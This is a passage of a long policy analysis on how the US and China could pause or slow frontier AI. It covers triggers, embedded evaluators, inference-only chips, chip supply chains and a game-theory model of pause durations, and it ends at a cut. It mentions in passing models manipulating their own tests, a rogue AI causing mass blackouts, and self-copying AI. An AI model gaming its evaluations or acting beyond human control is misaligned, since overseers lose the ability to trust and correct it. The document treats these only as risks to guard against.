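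Three months looks too short to get Plan A's monitoring equipment ready, which Astral Codex Ten estimated would take one to two years. Unless a crash programme was much faster, the two governments would have to renew the interim deal at least three times, and each renewal would give them another chance to leave. That is a good reason to start work on the equipment now.

### Deals that follow a disaster

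This president acts on a warning about the future, but other scenarios begin after something has already gone wrong. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) gives a short scenario that follows a warning shot, an incident that alarms governments into acting. The scenario combines checks that a country can carry out alone with checks that need the other side's cooperation.

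Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that has assessed AI risks for the US government, expect something much worse. In an interview with Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris gave the example of a rogue AI that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and causes two million deaths. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate in person afterwards. He rules out a treaty because the Senate would have to ratify it, and he says America doesn't yet have the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. A disaster on that scale would create the political will for a deal without making the technology to verify it ready.

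### What a short pause would cost the leader

The president's advisers would want to know how much of America's lead a pause would use up. The scramble scenario puts Chinese companies roughly six months behind, but its rough guess is that they would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the Americans stopped, because they would no longer have newer American models to learn from. On those figures, a three-month halt by America alone would use up between a fifth and a third of that time.

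ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the same point to support starting with domestic rules, as Kokotajlo now prefers. All of this assumes that nobody steals the weights of the best American model.

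### Shared warning signs and agreed brakes

Governments could also agree now on what would make them slow down later. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a permanent speed limit is unrealistic and proposes that the two countries negotiate when to slow down. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering, argues that they can do this without agreeing about censorship, privacy or military AI, because neither wants to lose control of a system that can copy itself, build its own successors or help someone make a biological weapon.

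The two countries would draw up a list of early warning signs, which might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does alone, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking skills, and an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development before any model reached it.

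A rival could see some of these signs much more easily than others. A jump in chip use may show up in a data centre's electricity consumption, but only people inside the company would know that a model had started manipulating its tests. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that it isn't worthwhile.

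Delay could be just as damaging. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. If the governments took two months to agree that a sign had appeared, AI could by then complete tasks about 22 per cent longer. If automated research made progress ten times faster, the tasks would be about seven times as long. A trigger is therefore least reliable when progress is fastest, unless governments set it early or make the brake automatic.

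Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (12 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The first is to place independent evaluators inside each company. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, they would have the same access as employees during training, and checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous abilities. Second, companies and governments would coordinate their pace, and third, the whole world would eventually do so, including China. Amodei wrote that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have", so he wants the lead over China to be as large as possible. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that he has since published a second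 part with five elements for legislation, and that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators.

The first step is useful even if the others fail, because evaluators would see signs that satellites miss. But as Wagman points out, evaluators in one American company can't tell Beijing whether another American company is cheating, or tell Washington anything about China. The second step has no clear starting point. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Unless someone names a figure, officials can always justify another delay by saying that America needs to get ahead first.

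### Moving resources away from the riskiest research

The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, also prefers a conditional slowdown, but a gentler one. Officials would decide which kinds of automated AI research were likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move researchers and chips to serving customers, developing applications like AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), making AI safer, or strengthening society's defences against it. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, but not so fast that a leap like Mythos came every day.

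Nobody has set these thresholds yet. The think tank wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for evaluating AI, to draft them with advice from companies and outside experts. Crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration of efforts to reallocate resources", so governments and companies could spend weeks arguing about what to do. The think tank doesn't claim that automation justifies such measures today, and it values the guidelines mainly as a way to plan ahead.

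Its other, more concrete proposals are to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and to hold a contest between teams from companies or government institutes. Each team would run a small data centre, sign mock agreements with the others, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would test monitoring equipment against determined opponents, which a simulation can't do.

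The Institute for Progress would also try to extend America's lead, from about eight months to more than two years in the best case, by tightening controls on chips and chip-making machines and stopping Chinese companies from training on the output of American models. A longer lead would give Washington more time but could make Beijing less willing to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it in second place permanently. He still wants America to threaten to throttle China's progress, but in order to get a mutual deal. That works only if Washington is willing to give up some of its advantage in return.

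Fist, Khan and colleagues admit in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of a slowdown outweigh the drawbacks. A slowdown could delay the benefits of better AI, and governments might carry it out badly. The danger is also uncertain. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, estimates with a simple model that AI will automate over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. But if chips are scarce or new discoveries become harder to make, full automation might only keep progress at its present rate.

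They would therefore accept only policies that target serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, are worth having even if the danger never arrives, don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and are hard to misuse. An immediate pause would not be worth having if the danger never arrived, whereas a conditional one could be, because it imposes little burden until a company crosses a threshold. They also fear that if nobody prepares, politicians might panic and, for example, ban new data centres, which would block useful applications along with dangerous research.

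### Pausing now or agreeing on a trigger

The scramble scenario opposes an immediate pause, mainly because there is no political will for one. It also says that AI development up to 2025 did more good than harm and taught researchers a lot about frontier systems, but that the risks are beginning to outweigh what researchers learn.

One reader disagreed, arguing that pausing now is simpler and more robust than agreeing to pause later at exactly the right moment. The closer AI is to a dangerous level when the pause begins, the less progress a cheater needs to make to reach it. Another reader doubted that the newest models had taught researchers much, since most of the interesting papers had used smaller ones. These are strong objections to a late trigger, though an early trigger would address the first.

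The political will to slow AI development may exist. josefely cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. But people who dislike the pace of AI may not be willing to accept the sacrifices a halt would require.

China's attitude is a better argument for a trigger. Chan (2026) reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese AI companies believe runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, and that officials seem to agree. The companies are trying to speed up to close the gap with America, so they have little reason to stop today, but they might be readier to promise to stop at a threshold they don't expect to reach soon. The Institute for Progress similarly hopes that people who disagree about how far AI can automate research could still agree on a threshold. But their disagreement would return as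 the threshold approached, and those who had thought the danger was remote would be inclined to dispute the measurements.

### Are rough checks good enough?

Hidden projects may matter little during a three-month halt. Under Plan A's assumptions, a hidden project would progress at about a twelfth of the world's pace before the deal, so in three months it would make about a week's worth of progress. A known data centre that secretly kept training would be much more dangerous. A large one could exceed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's training limit within hours, and satellite images can't show what its chips are computing.

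On-site inspectors would have a better chance of detecting violations. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside company staff, question them and examine the hardware. It argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to hide from them. On this view, only political will is missing, and America could create some by slowing its own companies and offering China a reciprocal audit. However, foreign inspectors would learn a great deal about each company's research.

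A reader of the scramble scenario suggested a less intrusive check. Inspectors could look between the racks of chips, without learning any secrets, to check that nobody had installed the fast network cables that large training runs use. They would also have to limit the ordinary network, as under Plan A. Companies could still use the chips to look for better algorithms. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given level of ability would fall by about a quarter in three months. That would be tolerable in a short deal, but the decline would become too large over a long one.

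The Institute for Progress expects that governments wanting a reliable deal today would have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut data centres down, and that intelligence agencies would play a large part. It warns that without better technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. This is a serious difficulty for the conditional proposals, because an inspector can confirm that a data centre has no power but will struggle to confirm that a company has moved its researchers to safer work or that AI does less than an agreed share of the research. Governments that agreed on a trigger now could avoid part of the problem by choosing a crude measure, such as switching off their largest training sites, but they would still need to know when to apply it.

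Even with better verification equipment, governments would still have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the Soviet Union offered three. Each government chose its number by weighing the risk of undetected tests against the risk of spying, not through a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

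The same article examines a more modest deal, in which America and China would declare large training runs in advance but could continue them under monitoring. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing, as with the incident alerts that Washington proposed in September. The deal would be easier to accept than a cap on AI's abilities, but a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

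## A pause built into chips that cannot train models

A short deal would leave the world's data centres full of chips that could resume training the day it ended. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would gradually replace those chips with ones that can run a finished model but are of no practical use for training a new one. Three of the researchers, the Berkeley economist Eichengreen, statistician Fithian and philosopher Holliday, summarized the paper for newspapers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English. They think the pause could last a decade or more.

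Under the plan, factories would stop making "training-capable" chips, such as those Nvidia sells for large data centres, and make inference-only chips instead. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. People could keep using existing AI models throughout. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday said that the new chips could also block any model that hadn't met safety standards. Neither people nor AI systems could use the chips to train a successor model.

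A government could get much the same result sooner by changing the rules for existing chips. The AI Futures Project suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute for inference. But a government could quickly repeal such a rule. Once most training-capable chips are gone, a country that wants to resume training has to manufacture new ones, which would give other countries time to notice.

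### Fixing a model in silicon

To answer a question, a chip multiplies numbers that represent the text by the model's weights, layer after layer. This only requires reading the weights. In training, the chip also works backwards from the error in each answer to calculate how every weight should change, then writes the new weights. It repeats this many thousands of times while exchanging updates with thousands of other chips. An inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations that training needs.

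Working backwards also consists mostly of multiplication, so a flexible chip can usually handle both training and inference. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Google's Ironwood and Amazon's Trainium2 as chips for both, and about 500,000 Trainium2 chips train and run Anthropic's Claude models. Even chips sold for inference may be able to train models. Scher and Thiergart mention a blog post that shows how to train one on Amazon's Inferentia. They conclude that a chip would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at training before it could reassure a rival, and estimate that developing one would take one to four years. A few existing chips may already qualify because they can perform operations only in a rigid order.

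A more drastic method is to build the model into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the startup Taalas's HC1, which contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with eight billion weights. Factories print chips by shining light through patterned masks, and the HC1's pattern includes the weights. A single transistor can store four bits of a weight and do the multiplication. The chip cannot overwrite these weights, so changing them means making new masks and a new chip. The HC1 therefore cannot carry out a training run that changes the weights thousands of times.

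This design is also fast. Ordinary AI chips use roughly 90 per cent of their energy to move data, including the weights, between memory and processor. The HC1 avoids most of that. Taalas claims, based on its own measurements, that the chip runs on about 200 watts and produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 such chips working together, although newer manufacturing methods could fit more weights on each.

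The HC1 does have some ordinary memory, which can hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Someone with a few training-capable chips could train an adapter on them and load it onto the HC1. The adapter might remove a model's refusal to help with weapons, though it probably wouldn't make an old model much more capable. Designers could leave out adapter support or make the chip reject unapproved adapters.

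The main drawback is that nobody can correct or replace a burned-in model without a new chip, as *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* in the Finnish trade magazine ETN points out. A military system would miss new kinds of targets that appeared after its model was trained. If users found a way around the safeguards of a model built into millions of chips, its owners would have to filter its inputs and outputs or scrap the hardware.

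Eichengreen and colleagues answer the commercial part of this objection. Chips built for a single model are unattractive today because a better model appears within months, and a pause would solve that problem but not the safety problem. Chips that can load any approved model would let companies fix mistakes, but governments would then depend on a digital lock, which a determined state might break given ten years.

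Companies whose models were built into the chips would also gain a great deal of power. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics fear a slowdown would entrench the leading laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulate them. Model-specific chips would make this worse, because a dissatisfied customer would have to buy new hardware to use a rival's model.

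### Who could block production

Chip-making is easier to control than most industries because it involves many difficult steps, several of which depend on very few suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an OECD finding that making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A shortage of just one chemical can stop production.

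| What a factory needs | Main suppliers | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns | ASML | The Netherlands |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss | Germany |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | Japan |
| Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on wafers | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan |
| High-purity gases | Linde, Air Liquide, Air Products | Several Western governments together |
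| Refined rare earths | A limited number of countries | China above all |
| High-purity quartz | A handful of locations | The countries with the deposits |
| Manufacture of the most advanced AI chips | TSMC, with about 90 per cent | Taiwan |

The lithography machines are the strongest point of control. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI Breakout Time*, an online essay on enforcing a pause, puts the price at about $400 million and notes that sales of that size are much easier to trace than sales of $40,000. A country that wanted to build its own machines would first have to develop advanced optics and lasers, and other countries could watch the suppliers and specialists for each.

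However, the same machines print training chips, inference chips and phone processors. Withholding the machines can punish a country that refuses to cooperate, but it can't block forbidden chips while allowing permitted ones. Inspectors would have to do that by working inside the chip factories and comparing the chips made there with an approved design. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that governments would have to monitor factories strictly.

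Older lithography machines are a gap in the plan if governments watch only the newest type. According to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, China imported roughly 90 of ASML's older immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate could approach or match American AI chip production within a decade. The proposed pause would also last a decade. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. The size of China's imports suggests that Chinese machines are not yet a good substitute.

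The controls would also affect the two powers unequally. Most of the suppliers in the table are in countries allied or friendly with the United States, so Washington could organise a blockade of China much more easily than Beijing could blockade America. Rare earths are China's main counterweight. Supply-chain controls are therefore better suited to maintaining a pause than to forcing one on an unwilling superpower. The paper covers only the case in which both countries want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has done so. If one refused, Fithian says, others could slow it down a lot but would find it much harder to stop it.

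### The chips that already exist

Halting production would leave millions of training-capable chips in use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that replacements would take years to arrive, and owners can't retire the old chips until then. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that changed designs take so long to reach production that research on them must begin before they are needed. Until the replacements arrive, governments would have to register the old chips, as under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, and check that nobody was training with them.

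Fithian answers that anyone cheating would need more chips than they could hide. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Going significantly beyond that would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while their owner convinced the world that they were serving customers. He adds that companies leave records when they buy chips, partly because they lose large tax deductions if they don't report the purchases. Those records would help catch a company that was cheating its own government, but they would be much less useful if the government itself was hiding the chips.

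A chip census that satisfied the United States might not satisfy China, because missing the same share of chips in each country would leave far more hidden in the United States. ChinaTalk's rough estimates for October 2026 are more than 30 million H100-equivalents in the United States and about one million in China, plus nearly another million that China can use in data centres abroad. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of the chips in each country, which would leave about 450,000 hidden in the United States and 15,000 in China. The hidden Chinese chips would need more than two years to repeat Astra's training, even if Astra's chips were no faster than H100s. The hidden American chips, if gathered in one place, could repeat it in about a month, or a few months if Astra's chips were several times faster.

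The plan has an advantage over other pauses because a hidden stock of chips that can train models could only shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing in an ordinary pause, so a country that secretly breaks the agreement reaches the frontier sooner. Under a hardwired pause, new chips couldn't train models, so a covert project couldn't use them to replace chips that wore out. A patient government could still preserve some older chips by storing them switched off.

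The transition is therefore the most dangerous period. Fithian concedes that the tools for checking existing chips are still in development and need time to become reliable. At first, a hardwired pause would depend on these tools as heavily as Plan A does, but it would depend on them less each year as owners retired the old chips. Owners would have good reason to ask for more time, since the old chips would still be valuable. The United States would also have far more of them to give up than China.

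### Whether it could last a decade

Eichengreen and colleagues say that how long the pause could last depends on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. They admit that cheating would become easier to hide as it did. Suppose that a dangerous model would need ten times Astra's training compute today, or about a million of the same chips for five months. The number of chips needed for the same five-month run would fall as follows:

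| Compute needed for a given ability, each year | Chips needed after five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | 330,000 | 107,000 |
| Halves | 31,000 | 980 |
| Falls to a third | 4,100 | 17 |

The last row uses the estimate behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty. At that pace, a decade would be far too long for a pause, because the hardware for a dangerous training run would by then fit in a small room. The claim that the pause could last a decade is believable only if efficiency improves much more slowly during it. It might, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But the small experiments behind many innovations could continue on leftover hardware, and companies could use their growing stock of inference-only chips to run AI systems that worked on better training methods. A decade-long hardwired pause would probably need some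 restriction on research as well.

More inference chips could also make existing models more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a developer can get much better results from a finished model by having it try a problem many times, reason for longer or work as an agent with other software. None of this requires training, so approved models would keep becoming more capable during the pause, perhaps well beyond what regulators saw in their tests. Regulators could retest the models as new methods appeared, or limit how many chips a company could devote to a single task.

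Eichengreen and colleagues argue that governments would keep the agreement because they are playing a repeated game. A country that cheats gains once, but if the agreement then collapses and both sides race, it does worse in every later round. This argument is good for most kinds of cooperation but weaker for superintelligence, because a country that expected one successful breach to give it permanent dominance wouldn't care about later rounds. The proposal relies on monitoring to catch a breach before it leads to such dominance. Eichengreen and colleagues also admit that American and Chinese policymakers may lack the patience to keep cooperating for years.

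### Scientific preserves and a restart

Some useful science, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, requires training new models. The paper therefore suggests "scientific preserves", sites under international control where researchers could still use training-capable chips. Users would have to declare their work and carry it out openly. The preserves resemble Plan A's research data centres, but they would be exceptions to a ban on frontier training, whereas companies use Plan A's centres to train their next frontier models.

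The preserves could also make it easier to decide when to end the pause. Long halts tend to deprive alignment researchers of new systems to study, and a preserve could let them train and test slightly stronger models under supervision. The members would have to permit some of the work that the pause is meant to stop, so they would need to agree on a limit for each experiment. As owners elsewhere retired their old chips, the preserves would come to hold most of the world's legal training capacity, and a host country could gain a large lead by seizing one. Several small preserves in different countries would be safer than one large one, but more expensive to guard.

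Eichengreen and colleagues' article sets no terms for resuming development outside the preserves, but the hardware would at least prevent a sudden restart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the AI Futures Project's warning that compute left unused under an international agreement could make progress very fast once the agreement ends. Inference-only chips can't add to that danger directly, and companies would have to wait for factories to make new training chips.

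The chip factories could still be a problem. After ten years of making inference chips for a growing market, they would probably be much larger than today's, and they could make enormous numbers of training chips once they switched designs. The members could limit this with tradable permits like those in Plan A, starting with a small number of new chips for the preserves. They would also have to deal with the owners of model-specific chips, who would have reason to oppose a restart because their hardware would lose much of its value as soon as a better model appeared.

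## A model of how long a pause can last

A pause is stable only while each country would still have time to respond if it caught the other cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 preprint by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how that time changes. In the main example, a leading country and its rival can keep a pause going for 18.9 months before monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. Gan chose most of the numbers for illustration, so the reasoning matters more than the 18.9-month figure.

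### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan places each country's AI on one scale, from 0, where it can do all machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader begins at 0, six months ahead of the follower, and would take 18 months to reach 1 at full speed.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by copying its methods. The wider the gap, the more there is to learn:

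follower's progress per month = a + δG

Here a is the progress from the follower's own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning.

Suppose the gap is 6 units and the follower advances 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from learning. Then δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13. A leader moving at the same speed is six months ahead. If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. When the gap is down to 3 units, learning adds only 0.4 units a month. The follower covers the first 3 units in just under four months but needs more than eight for the rest. The general formula is:

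catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The natural logarithm of a number, written ln, is the power to which e (about 2.718) must be raised to give that number. In this example, the catch-up time is 7.5 × ln 5, or about 12 months, twice the original lead.

Nobody has measured how much China learns from America in this sense, so Gan infers it from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, that America leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. With a six-month lead, these judgements are consistent only if about 80 per cent of China's progress comes from learning. The share is 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would roughly double if it couldn't follow American companies. That measures something slightly different, but it also suggests that learning matters a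 great deal.

### The price of deterring a cheat

The second part of the model is a game between the two governments. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If monitoring detects cheating in time, the other country can restart its own programme.

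Gan gives survival a value of 1 and sole strategic control a further value of 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country's payoff is the value it would get, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, minus its cost:

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10 per cent | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | C = 2.5 |
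| It cheats and the other never responds | 20 per cent | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | T = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40 per cent | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | R = 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20 per cent | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | S = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries would race. The threat to restart is credible because a country that catches the other cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

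Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a continuing breach, and w the response window, the number of months in which a discovery would still be useful. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheat who escapes gets T, and one who doesn't gets R. Both countries have already paid for the monitoring, so its cost doesn't affect this choice. Cheating doesn't pay if:

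e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Rearranging, the chance of escape must be no more than (C − R) ÷ (T − R), which is 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68 per cent. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = 0.383

The symbol ξ (xi) measures how tempting it is to cheat. Monitoring at level m costs each country ηm, where η (eta) is 27 in the example. A country will accept the agreement only if this cost is no more than its gain from cooperating, C − R, which is 1.5. Combining the two requirements gives the central condition:

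ηξ/w ≤ C − R

With the example's numbers, 27 × 0.383 ÷ w must be at most 1.5, so the window w must be at least 6.89 months. If the countries differ, there must be enough monitoring to deter the country that is harder to deter, and it must be cheap enough for the country that gains less.

This is a low standard of deterrence, because cheating still succeeds 68 per cent of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. A government that feared permanent defeat would want cheating to succeed much less often, but even reducing the chance to 50 per cent would cost 1.56 at the start of the pause, slightly more than the whole gain from cooperating. Reducing it to 10 per cent would cost about 5.2. Countries that wanted that much assurance would need far cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

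### Why the time to respond shrinks

During a pause, neither country's AI advances, but both countries keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, so each year of the pause doubles the speed at which the follower could do its own research.

In the simple example, a would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 after one year and to 0.8 after two. The catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 7.5 × ln 3, or about 8.2 months, and then to 7.5 × ln 2, or about 5.2. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as AI improves, gives similar results:

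| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month (m) | Cost of monitoring | Can the pause continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months and the cost rises above 1.5. Inspections could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay for them. An inspection schedule that was adequate at first can also become too slow. If the follower started cheating in month 12 and inspectors discovered it ten months later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

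The shrinking window is a reason to limit chip production as well as chip use. If both countries stopped adding compute, the follower's catch-up time in the model would stop shrinking. It would also start above 12 months, because that figure assumes compute keeps growing while the follower catches up. Even halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the catch-up time to 13.3 months. Plan A lets compute grow fourfold a year, the rate Gan assumes, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty would let its council cap chip production.

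In Gan's scenario, however, the cheating country secretly restarts its entire national programme. Plan A estimates that a covert project with only a small fraction of the world's chips would need more than a decade. Inspectors should find it much easier to notice a whole country's data centres restarting, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

### Changing one input at a time

Suppose monitoring costs half as much, so that η is 13.5. The window then has to be only 13.5 × 0.383 ÷ 1.5, or 3.45 months, and the pause is still worth its cost in month 24. It remains so until month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause in the example would end before a cheat could catch up, so the game no longer applies. Other changes have these effects:

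| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has equal compute but is still six months behind | Never |
| The leader would win 60 per cent of the control in a race | 2.9 |

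Equal safety research helps because it makes a joint pause safer, and so more valuable, without changing the gain from cheating. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk during a 36-month joint pause by about a third.

The result for equal compute is awkward for Plan A, which involves publishing research and aims for dozens of companies to catch up. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, so it would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12. If the two countries were also equal in ability, a country that cheated would immediately be ahead, and the pause could work only if a small lead wasn't decisive. If a country needed the equivalent of a 12-month lead to gain a lasting advantage, the pause would be worthwhile until month 12.4. If a six-month lead were enough, the pause would never be worthwhile.

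The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on assuming a moderate chance of catastrophe. The game uses 40 per cent for a race and 10 per cent for a pause, which Gan presents as the risks governments perceive. In Gan's simulation of AI development, the chance is 80 per cent in a race and 2.3 per cent in a 36-month joint pause. With those figures, a country that caught another cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible at first. Safety research would make the threat credible after 6.1 months, but by month 10.4 monitoring would cost too much. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were only 28 per cent, there would be less to gain from a pause, and it would be worthwhile for only about three days.

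### Progress in algorithms

In Gan's model, both countries stop all capability research while they comply, so algorithms don't improve and only compute grows. Under a real ban, some research would probably continue. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months, since better algorithms also make fixed limits on training compute less effective.

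How fast algorithms improve is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the falling price of running models, and finds that the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.8 for training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 3 to 6, and Barnett reports estimates as high as 60.

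A rough way to compare these rates with Gan's is to treat better algorithms as extra compute. If chips alone double compute every six months, the combined growth would be:

| Estimate | Yearly improvement in algorithms | Chips and algorithms together double every |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreements Have a Clock*, during a pause | None | 6 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 3.6 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 4 to 2.6 months |
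| *From AGI to ASI* | 3- to 6-fold | 3.3 to 2.6 months |
| Barnett | 3- to 60-fold | 3.3 to 1.5 months |

In Gan's model, the pause ends earlier, in month 10.9, if algorithmic efficiency doubles every three months. At Tadepalli's rate of improvement, it would therefore end between months 10.9 and 18.9. If a ban cut research to a tenth of its former level, as Scher guesses it might, and progress fell in proportion, algorithms would improve by only about 10 per cent a year and the end date would hardly change.

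Progress might also slow without a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that many measured gains come from using more compute, because some methods help only in large training runs. Tadepalli includes one estimate that improvements which help at every scale amount to just 9 per cent a year. That would be reassuring about small hidden clusters, but less so about a government restarting a national programme in its largest data centres.

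### Assumptions and omissions

None of the model's main inputs is a direct measurement. The lead, the catch-up time, the 18-month course of development and its 75 per cent risk at full speed are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the model's rates of learning and research follow from them. The growth of compute is an assumption, though a reasonable one. According to *From AGI to ASI*, chips deliver 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year and spending grows 2.5-fold, so compute grows almost fourfold. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values of survival and control, which help to determine the date.

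Gan, the sole author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, then checked all the output. Readers can confirm the 6.89-month threshold by hand, but the catch-up times come from a simulation that another researcher should reproduce.

The game also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the leader after a year, but the leader would restart in month 36 and reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

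The model has only two players, so it leaves out any third country that could catch up while both paused. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that catching up would take a couple of years. The model also treats each government and its companies as one actor. It places countries on a single scale, so it can't represent one that is behind in general but ahead in hacking or robotics, where a narrow lead might be decisive. Its inspectors never raise a false alarm, and monitoring uses resources but exposes no secrets. Adding these problems would probably shorten the pause. On the other hand, Gan considers one decision at a time, and governments that expected to renew an agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by breaking it.

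## US–China talks so far and the record of arms control

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. Their governments set up regular talks and promised to warn each other about serious accidents. They announced no limits on model training, chip numbers or AI research, and neither side gained a right to inspect the other's data centres.

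### What the two governments have agreed

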